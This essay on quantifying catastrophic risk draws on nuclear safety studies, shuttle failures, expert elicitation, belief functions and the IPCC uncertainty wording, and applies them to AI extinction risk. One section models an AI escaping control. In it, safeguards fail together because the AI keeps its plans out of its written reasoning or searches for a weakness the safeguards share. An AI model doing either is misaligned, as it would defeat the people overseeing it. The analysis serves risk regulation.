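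Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and about 60 others spent three years on the Reactor Safety Study. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. American reactors of the kind they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record alone could show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit. Its executive summary stated that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a given year.

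After Congressman Morris Udall and others criticised the study, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had poor data on some components, used faulty statistics and dealt badly with failures that shared a cause. It also gave plant staff too little credit for improvising, which could have made the estimate too high. The group still judged the method sound. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

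The study's defenders agreed that its error bars were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie 1979) withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and saying that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The commission still allowed staff to use the study's method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not to make its probabilities the principal basis for any decision.

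Ten weeks later, a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. At the study's upper limit of 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low.

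Yet the accident also revived the study's reputation. The study had been more useful for identifying what to fix than for measuring how safe reactors were. Rasmussen's team had named operator errors and small coolant leaks as important causes of meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these causes too little attention. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* notes that none of the study's sequences matched the accident exactly, though one came close. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

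### How regulators question experts

Fault trees can't supply every number. For example, engineers couldn't run enough full-scale core melts to measure how often the containment building held. For *Severe Accident Risks*, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, analysts put such questions to seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.

The experts first learned about common errors such as overconfidence and practised on questions with known answers. They then heard presentations of the evidence, often over several days, and had one to four months to do their own analyses. When the panels met again, members discussed their methods but not their probabilities, because people tend to move towards the group's view. Each expert then gave probabilities in a private interview, usually with one analyst trained in elicitation and another who knew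 the subject. The analysts wrote down the expert's reasons, and the expert checked the record.

The analysts gave every expert equal weight, citing studies in which this simple method had done best. But for earthquakes they had two sets of estimates from rival programmes, one funded by the NRC and one by the electricity industry. Both programmes had used expert panels to interpret the data for sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC considered both sets equally valid, so the analysts gave separate results for each. This let readers see whether the choice of panel mattered, which an average would have hidden.

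The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative to weighting experts equally. In his method, experts also answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give low, middle and high values, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's range about twice. An expert who misses eight times gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

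The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one. Analysts can test reactor experts on pressures and temperatures from experiments they haven't seen. For AI extinction, the XPT found no clear relationship between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates, so nobody yet knows which test questions would identify the better judges. If the test results put 90% of the weight on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and 10% on the AI experts' 3%, the average would be about 0.64%, compared with 1.7% under equal weights. The $200 billion rule would pass either way, even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk.

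### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world has now had enough nuclear accidents to compare with the predictions, but people disagree about how to count them. *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (New York Times, 2011) reported the physicist Cochran's count of every reactor with core damage since 1957. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers used only Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Windscale. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, based its calculation on four meltdowns. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, also considered whether accidents at the same site are independent.

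| Count | Accidents included | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 12 reactors with core damage | about 1 in 1,250 |
| WISE International | 4 meltdowns | 1 in 3,625 |
| Rose and Sweeting | core-melt accidents | 1 in 3,704 |
| IMechE | 3 accidents | 1 in 4,600 |

Three of Cochran's 12 accidents were at Fukushima, where one tsunami caused all three. Counting them as a single accident would lower the rate to about 1 in 1,500. Some of the others happened in reactor types that no longer run commercially. If operators had learned from these accidents, the old ones would be weak evidence about today's risk, but Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning.

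Rasmussen's team predicted a rate of 1 in 20,000 for American water-cooled reactors. Every rate in the table is at least four times that, but the only core melt at a commercial American plant of that kind was at Three Mile Island. One melt in roughly 4,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 160,000, so decades of operation have barely tested the prediction.

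How far the observed accident rate exceeds the predicted rate depends as much on which prediction is used as on the count of accidents. The observed rate of 1 in 3,625 is 275 times a 1990 estimate for major accidents. The count was made just after Fukushima, and if the rate is rounded down to 1 in 5,000 to allow for that timing, it is only about twice the estimated rate of core melts.

Manufacturers claim much lower accident rates for newer designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* cites claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR and about one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. At the AP1000's claimed rate, the 439 reactors operating in 2011 would have had one accident about every 4,500 years. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the historical record is enough to reject the industry's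 analyses with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. The record of older reactors can't directly refute a claim about a new design, but it is a reason to suspect that the analysts have left something out.

The sociologist John Downer thinks this problem has no technical solution. Engineers can calculate the effect of the failures they have thought of, but not of the others, and no test is long enough to reveal them all. Downer argues that airliners are extremely reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from millions of hours of flight, including the crashes. Reactors are too few and too varied for that. His argument is strong against figures like one in two million, but weaker against using fault trees to find which valve to replace, since a plant can become safer without anyone knowing exactly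 how safe it is.

### When managers and engineers disagree

NASA's experience with the space shuttle shows that even good knowledge of a system's components can fail to reach the people who make decisions. Engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per launch, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were.

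The managers' figure was a goal that people may have come to treat as an estimate. When an AI company gives a low probability of catastrophe, a government should ask whether that figure also began as a goal.

The engineers also knew which part was likely to fail, as Price recounts. Six months before *Challenger* exploded, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the booster rockets, warned its managers in a memo that the rubber seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA objected. A better probability would not have helped much, because the people who wanted the launch also had the power to dismiss the warning.

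The NRC's reforms addressed this weakness as well as the arithmetic. The NRC promised proper outside review of its risk assessments, and it had separated from the agency that promoted nuclear power. Today it calls its approach "risk-informed," meaning that officials combine probabilities with engineering judgment rather than relying on a calculation alone to decide whether a plant may run.

### An AI catastrophe as a chain of events

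Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing the paths from a system's capabilities to harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts in a pilot study used results from the hacking test Cybench to estimate probabilities. A test score can show what a model is able to do, and the experts judge what would follow.

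Nuclear analysts routinely report how uncertain their estimates are, but this is still rare in AI research. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. In three-quarters of cases, researchers gave no estimate of how much their results might vary. Hiring is far easier to study than catastrophe, because employers make hiring decisions every day.

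Breaking a risk into steps doesn't guarantee agreement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that research on more dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would spread, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues recommend more use of structured expert elicitation, which would at least record the reasons for such disagreements.

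For an AI that escapes human control, the evidence gets thinner along the chain:

| Step | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| A developer builds a model capable enough to be dangerous | Test scores and their trend over time |
| The model acts against its developer's intentions | Tests on current models, which may not apply to stronger ones |
| Safeguards miss it | Trials in which testers plant misbehaviour and count how much gets through |
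| People fail to regain control | Drills and ordinary computer failures, but no case with a highly capable AI |
| Everyone dies or permanently loses power | None |

An analyst can therefore measure parts of the first three steps, but has to rely on judgment for the last two. A nuclear analyst has better evidence for the end of the chain, because physicists and doctors know a good deal about how radiation spreads and affects people.

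Shared causes of failure are also a greater danger with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds an AI that tries to take control, and three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts. Assume the AI tries once and catastrophe follows if all three safeguards miss the attempt. If the safeguards fail independently, the risk is 20% of 0.1%, or 0.02%. If the $200 billion rule removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 0.045%, so at 0.02% the government should reject it.

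Suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause, for instance because all three rely on a model's written reasoning and the AI has learned to keep its plans out of it. All three then fail together about 5% of the time, which makes the risk 1%, and the rule is easily worth its cost. Even a shared cause that defeats all the safeguards once in 750 attempts is enough to change the decision. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same 10% miss rate whether or not the misses share a cause, so developers have to test them together.

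Unlike a pump, an AI trying to escape might search for a weakness that its safeguards share, and past failure rates would then be a poor guide to future ones. Developers also replace their models so often that they have little time to learn from one before releasing the next, whereas Downer attributes the safety of airliners to slow change.

These problems also affect proposals for numerical limits on AI risk. The NRC's goal, as given in Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*, is no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, with a significant release of radioactive material in no more than a tenth of those accidents. The commission says all American reactors meet this goal, but it bases that claim on calculations, not on actual experience. This is one reason to let risk thresholds inform decisions about AI without determining them, as Koessler, Schuett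 and Anderljung advise.

The nuclear goal's focus on limiting core damage is worth copying, because core damage usually comes before any harm to the public, and people can survive and investigate it. An AI regulator could limit how often a model's misbehaviour gets past its developer's safeguards, instead of limiting the probability of extinction. Even this would be hard to verify at nuclear standards. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards succeed, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes, and the model would have to behave in the tests as it does in ordinary use.

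## Report how firm the estimate is

Two advisers can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 3%, one after years of research and the other after an afternoon's reading. A government can't tell from the figure which adviser is likely to give a different answer next month. That matters a great deal if the government could wait and learn more, though it may not if it has to decide today.

*Credal resilience*, a short reference entry, compares two coins like those that illustrated Keynes's weight of evidence. Coin A is well tested and coin B has never been tossed, yet a reasonable person gives each a 50% chance of landing heads. Suppose coin A has landed heads in 100 of 200 tosses, and every degree of bias was equally likely for each coin at the start. The probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). If the next toss lands heads, that probability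 rises from 50% to about 50.2% (102/203) for coin A and to about 67% (2/3) for coin B.

A probability's resilience is how little new evidence is likely to move it. Coin A's 50% is resilient, unlike coin B's, and it also has more weight. Weight and resilience usually go together, but resilience also depends on what people are about to find out. For example, astronomers who have tracked an asteroid for months may still expect next week's observations to settle whether it will hit the Earth. Their estimate has a lot of weight but little resilience.

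Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure of an estimate should still state it precisely and say how much it might change. Someone whose best guess is 37% could add, for example, that another hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. Saying "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" instead loses information and still doesn't tell listeners how unsure the speaker is.

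Anyone who reports a shift like this should check that the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average zero. Doubling from 37% adds 37 percentage points and halving subtracts 18.5, so halving has to be twice as likely as doubling.

Most forecasters gain little from saying 37% instead of 40%, and listeners may mistake an unrounded number for a sign of expertise. The statement about resilience is the more useful part of Lewis's proposal, and it would help even an adviser who prefers round numbers.

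### What a reader can do with each kind of report

| What the adviser reports | Example | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3% | calculate an expected loss |
| Interval | 0.1% to 10% | check whether the decision changes within it |
| Full distribution | a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 12%, otherwise 2% | calculate the average, and the chance that the risk is above break-even |
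| Expected shift | 3% now; after a year's study, a one-in-ten chance of 12%, otherwise 2% | judge whether to wait |

The last two rows contain the same numbers but mean different things. A distribution can include uncertainty that nobody will resolve for decades, while an expected shift includes only the uncertainty that a year's work would resolve.

An interval is hard to use unless the adviser explains what it represents. In the XPT, the range that covers the middle half of the AI experts' answers measures disagreement between people. A single adviser's interval might instead represent the set of probabilities that the evidence allows, or the range in which their estimate will probably end up after more study.

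Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of an estimate with 90% confidence that the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Over ten years, that range becomes 1 in 10,000 to about 52%. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to a single prediction by taking its middle or one of its ends. If the upper end stays high after years of research, that is a reason to take the risk more seriously, though some people may decide that experts know too little for it to deserve attention.

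### Three kinds of confidence

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, the deputy director of intelligence said 60%, and some said 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50%. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They would have given Obama one combined estimate and told him how far it might shift within a month.

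They show why the shift matters by comparing reports that all start at 70%. In one, analysts have run out of ways to learn more, and a month later they are equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, analysts have a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The second report gives a president much more reason to wait.

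Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, later divided confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of the available evidence:** how far the estimate depends on evidence about the case, and how far on the analyst's initial assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could disagree.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much further study is likely to change the estimate.

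A probability can be high even when the evidence for it is weak. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but he had low confidence in that judgement because analysts had not found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor because his policy required an imminent threat.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three parts on 223 national security professionals, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. All three affected their judgments. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether they wanted to gather more information before acting. Even when the analysts in the story expected to learn little more, respondents were more willing to delay if those analysts disagreed. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts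 and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences depended consistently on the question. This shows that untrained people can tell the three apart, but not that their ratings are accurate.

Estimates of AI extinction risk do badly on the first two parts, because they rest heavily on assumptions and informed people disagree by orders of magnitude. Yet new evidence may not change them much. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even one of the best questions that could be settled by 2030 was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. A government could reasonably argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the evidence is too weak to justify taking models away from their users. It would be harder to justify waiting a year on the grounds that experts will know much more by then.

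### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes a larger change. Lohn thinks most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance, and that a single probability hides this.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces might all have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from only the faces you have seen, it is 1/3.

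Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't be one (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts them to a probability with the formula *p* = *C*/(*C* + *N*), so very different triplets can produce the same probability:

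| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first triplet knows a lot and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while one with the second knows almost nothing and can't rule it out.

Lohn also shows that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration could in theory agree about the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics' initial 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief, 0.0005, and would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups about this, so we can't tell whether it is true.

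The formula is a weak point because it leaves out ignorance. It gives a probability of 100% for someone with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99]. Another method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives this person 50.5% and raises the sceptics' 0.1% to about 25%. If the $200 billion rule removes a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of catastrophe of 0.45%, so the choice of method would decide whether the sceptics should support it.

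### Combining two experts

Lohn combines two experts' estimates by multiplying their numbers. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, and the other is 20% and 80% certain, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's is against it.

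Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The results also depend on how an analyst interprets the original 15% and 20%:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
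| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules assume that the experts are independent. In a footnote to their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is importing arms and moves to 30%, and the other learns of air force exercises and moves to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would go higher, to about 84% if the two discoveries are independent evidence. If both had read the same report instead, their combined estimate should be between 30% and 40%.

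Most AI experts have read the same arguments, so multiplying their estimates can give badly wrong results. If neither group in the XPT admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their medians of 0.38% and 3% into about 0.012%. This is far below both because the method treats each low estimate as new evidence against catastrophe. The $200 billion rule would then fail even if it removed a tenth of the risk, although it would pass on either group's own figure. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.011% and a plausibility of 3.4%, which lie on opposite sides of the 0.045% break-even probability.

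Lohn recognises this problem and recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. This method raises each expert's probabilities to a power (the square root, for two equally weighted experts), multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products to add up to one. For the XPT medians it gives about 1.1%, which is a much more sensible summary of the views of two groups that spent months reading each other's arguments.

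### What belief leaves out

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, objected that belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty. Belief gives the chance that the component *must* be faulty because nothing else could explain the evidence, so an engineer who relied on it might replace the wrong parts. A government similarly needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, even if nobody can prove it will happen.

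Pearl concluded that beliefs updated in this way can't serve as a basis for rational decisions. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl noted that all the commentators acknowledged problems with using the method to guide decisions. Some proposed converting the results back into probabilities, which made Pearl wonder whether the extra detail was worth keeping.

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief and plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl added that the available methods for combining evidence can't use that richness.

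Lohn accepts several of the other criticisms. The rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and no single rule suits every case. Experts' beliefs, like their probabilities, are an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and they may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. Lohn replies that they might also be more accurate, since it can be easier to judge whether a witness is reliable than whether the testimony is true. Nobody has a track record that could settle this, but Lohn's main aim is to help people understand and communicate risk. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

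Those two questions are worth asking even if a government never uses the arithmetic, because an adviser who says 3% on the basis of strong evidence against catastrophe is giving different advice from one who says 3% for lack of evidence either way.

### When the spread changes the decision

If a government goes by expected value and faces a single choice that it can't postpone or reverse, only the average probability matters. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn it comes from should put the chance of red at 60%, because any other answer would treat one urn as more likely than the other. Under a cautious rule such as maximin, the ends of the range would matter too.

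They conclude that, without further information, a reader should treat a range as its midpoint. This works for 40% to 80% but can mislead when a range covers several orders of magnitude. The midpoint of 0.1% to 10% is about 5%. But if an adviser considers each doubling within that range equally likely, the risk is as likely to be below 1% as above it, and the average is about 2.1%. If the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, it breaks even when the risk is about 4.5%, so it would be worth adopting based on the midpoint but not the average.

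A chain of uncertain steps can also put the average far above the median. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and an adviser thinks the probability of each step, given the ones before it, is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Suppose too that learning the probability of one step wouldn't change the adviser's view of the others. The adviser's average probability of catastrophe is then about 6%, while the median is about 0.8%.

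| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |
| one | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| three | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| four | 1 in 16 | 66% |

The median risk is 0.81%, but the average is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of that average comes from the bottom row. The adviser could truthfully say that the risk is probably below 1%, but a minister who heard only this would reject a rule that breaks even at 4.5%. At the average risk, the rule's expected benefit is $275 billion, more than its $200 billion cost. If the same unknown fact determined all four steps, making their probabilities all 10% or all 90%, the average would be about 33%.

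Whether the government should wait depends on how much of this uncertainty it can resolve. Suppose the rule costs $20 billion a year for ten years and provides a tenth of its benefit each year. The government can also fund a one-year study at negligible cost. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost if the study reveals which case is true, and if it reveals nothing.

| Choice | Study reveals the true risk | Study reveals nothing |
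|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule for ten years | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $178 billion | $68 billion |
| Adopt it now, then keep or repeal it after a year | $186 billion | $75 billion |

The probability of catastrophe is 6.25% in both columns. Waiting is worth more than $100 billion if the study settles the question, and loses about $7.5 billion if it settles nothing. A real study would fall somewhere in between, and an adviser can help by estimating how much it would settle.

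A rule that the government can repeal does at least as well as the alternatives in either column. This holds only if the government is willing to repeal the rule and its costs end on repeal. A requirement to test models might meet both conditions, but a ban might not, because a company that has moved its laboratory abroad to avoid it may not come back.

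## Put the estimate into words: the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

Ministers are more likely to read a sentence about a risk than a distribution or a table of expected shifts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the words its authors use in such sentences. One set describes how probable something is, and another describes how well the evidence supports it.

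Intelligence analysts wanted fixed meanings long before climate scientists did, because vague phrases could be misread. In the report before the Bay of Pigs, "a fair chance" meant about 30%. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, proposed a standard list of phrases with numbers attached, and American and British agencies later drew up their own. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that the two agencies' lists differed on every phrase. "Very likely" meant 80–95% to the Americans and 75–85% to the British. The British list also had gaps, including one between 10% and 15%. The AI experts in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, which was "very unlikely" on the American list but matched no phrase on the British one.

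### Two scales and a rule

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the climate panel's system in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale has seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
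| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%, and should give numbers when they know enough. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean they have no idea. Someone who followed Scott Alexander's advice and said 50% out of complete ignorance would break this rule.

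To set a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. There is no formula for combining the two, so they use judgment to choose a level from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other number. It covers roughly the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts, the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion, but not the third, how much new information might change the answer.

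What authors may report depends on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| Little, because the processes are poorly understood or nobody can measure them | evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | a likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
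| The probability of an event, or a full distribution | the probability, with high or very high confidence behind it |

Authors must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each main finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a view before the group discussion, because groups can become overconfident.

*Confident, likely, or both* (2020) notes that the IPCC had not updated this system since 2010. The panel used it again in its 2021 and 2022 reports.

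### One finding, written twice

The IPCC has used both scales to assess the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In 2007 it judged a "large abrupt transition" in the circulation this century very unlikely, meaning a probability below 10%. In 2021 it had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but gave no likelihood. It added that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather.

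The 2021 wording gives governments no upper limit on the probability, although scientists had 14 more years of research to draw on. But it shows that they knew much more about what a collapse would do than about whether one would happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend separating consequences from likelihood in this way when the consequences would be severe.

Fixed terms also help readers follow a finding over time. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the panel said in 2001 that humans were "likely" causing global warming, then changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. A reader who knows the scale can see that the probability rose from at least 66% to at least 95%.

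### How readers take the terms

Most readers don't know the scale. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and say what probability the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

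*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. The table gives the median reading from the Illinois experiment and the share of people in the international study whose reading fell inside the IPCC's band.

| Term | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers printed | Read as intended, no numbers | Read as intended, numbers printed |
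|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

In every sample of the international study, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In Illinois, the median reading was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" when the sentence had no numbers. A minister who took "very unlikely" to mean 33% would overestimate a 3% risk by a factor of 11.

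Printing the numbers raised the overall share of correct readings in the international study from 27% to 40%, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. That is a large improvement, but most people still gave a probability outside the printed range. Budescu told the reporters that readers may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answers. Readers might well do the same with a sentence about AI extinction.

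N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told Verma and colleagues that he saw no need to change the format, since policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people generally assume that others mean the same thing by "likely" as they do and so wouldn't notice a misunderstanding.

Ho and colleagues instead based the bands on how Americans interpreted each term, which put "very unlikely" at 0–15% and "very likely" at 75–100%. British readers' estimates fell inside these bands up to 50% of the time, compared with 27% for the IPCC's. Some of the gain probably comes from widening the extreme bands, since a wider band includes more answers however people interpret the terms. For AI risk, a wider band at the bottom would also hide more of the disagreement.

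The word "unlikely" can also make readers think that scientists disagree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read a forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took the phrases to mean similar probabilities, on average 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also drew attention to reasons why the outcome would not happen. In another experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% worked about as well as "a small probability".

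An adviser who wants a minister to prepare for a 3% risk should therefore write "a small probability (about 3%)" rather than "very unlikely".

### Two findings about AI

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) recommends that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when writing for the public, and put the number in brackets after each term. The IPCC's confidence scale would change the debate about p(doom) more than the likelihood terms would, as two draft findings show.

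One finding is about something researchers can measure. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). "Complexity" could mean several things, and Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before giving it a probability. The draft therefore defines complexity as the time a skilled person would need for the task. The other finding is about extinction. The ratings are illustrative, and a panel of experts might choose different ones.

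| | Measured capability | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months | AI will cause human extinction by 2100 |
| Evidence | medium: repeated tests, but on a narrow set of tasks | limited: arguments, tests on today's models and expert forecasts |
| Agreement | high | low: medians of 0.38% and 3% in the XPT, and a far wider spread between individuals |
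| Confidence | high | none given |
| Likelihood | "likely", if enough separate measurements fall in this range | none given |

In a summary for ministers, the capability finding would end with "(high confidence)". It covers only the past, so a forecast of whether the trend will continue until 2030 would need a separate entry, probably with lower confidence. The extinction finding might read: "Experts disagree widely about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement)."

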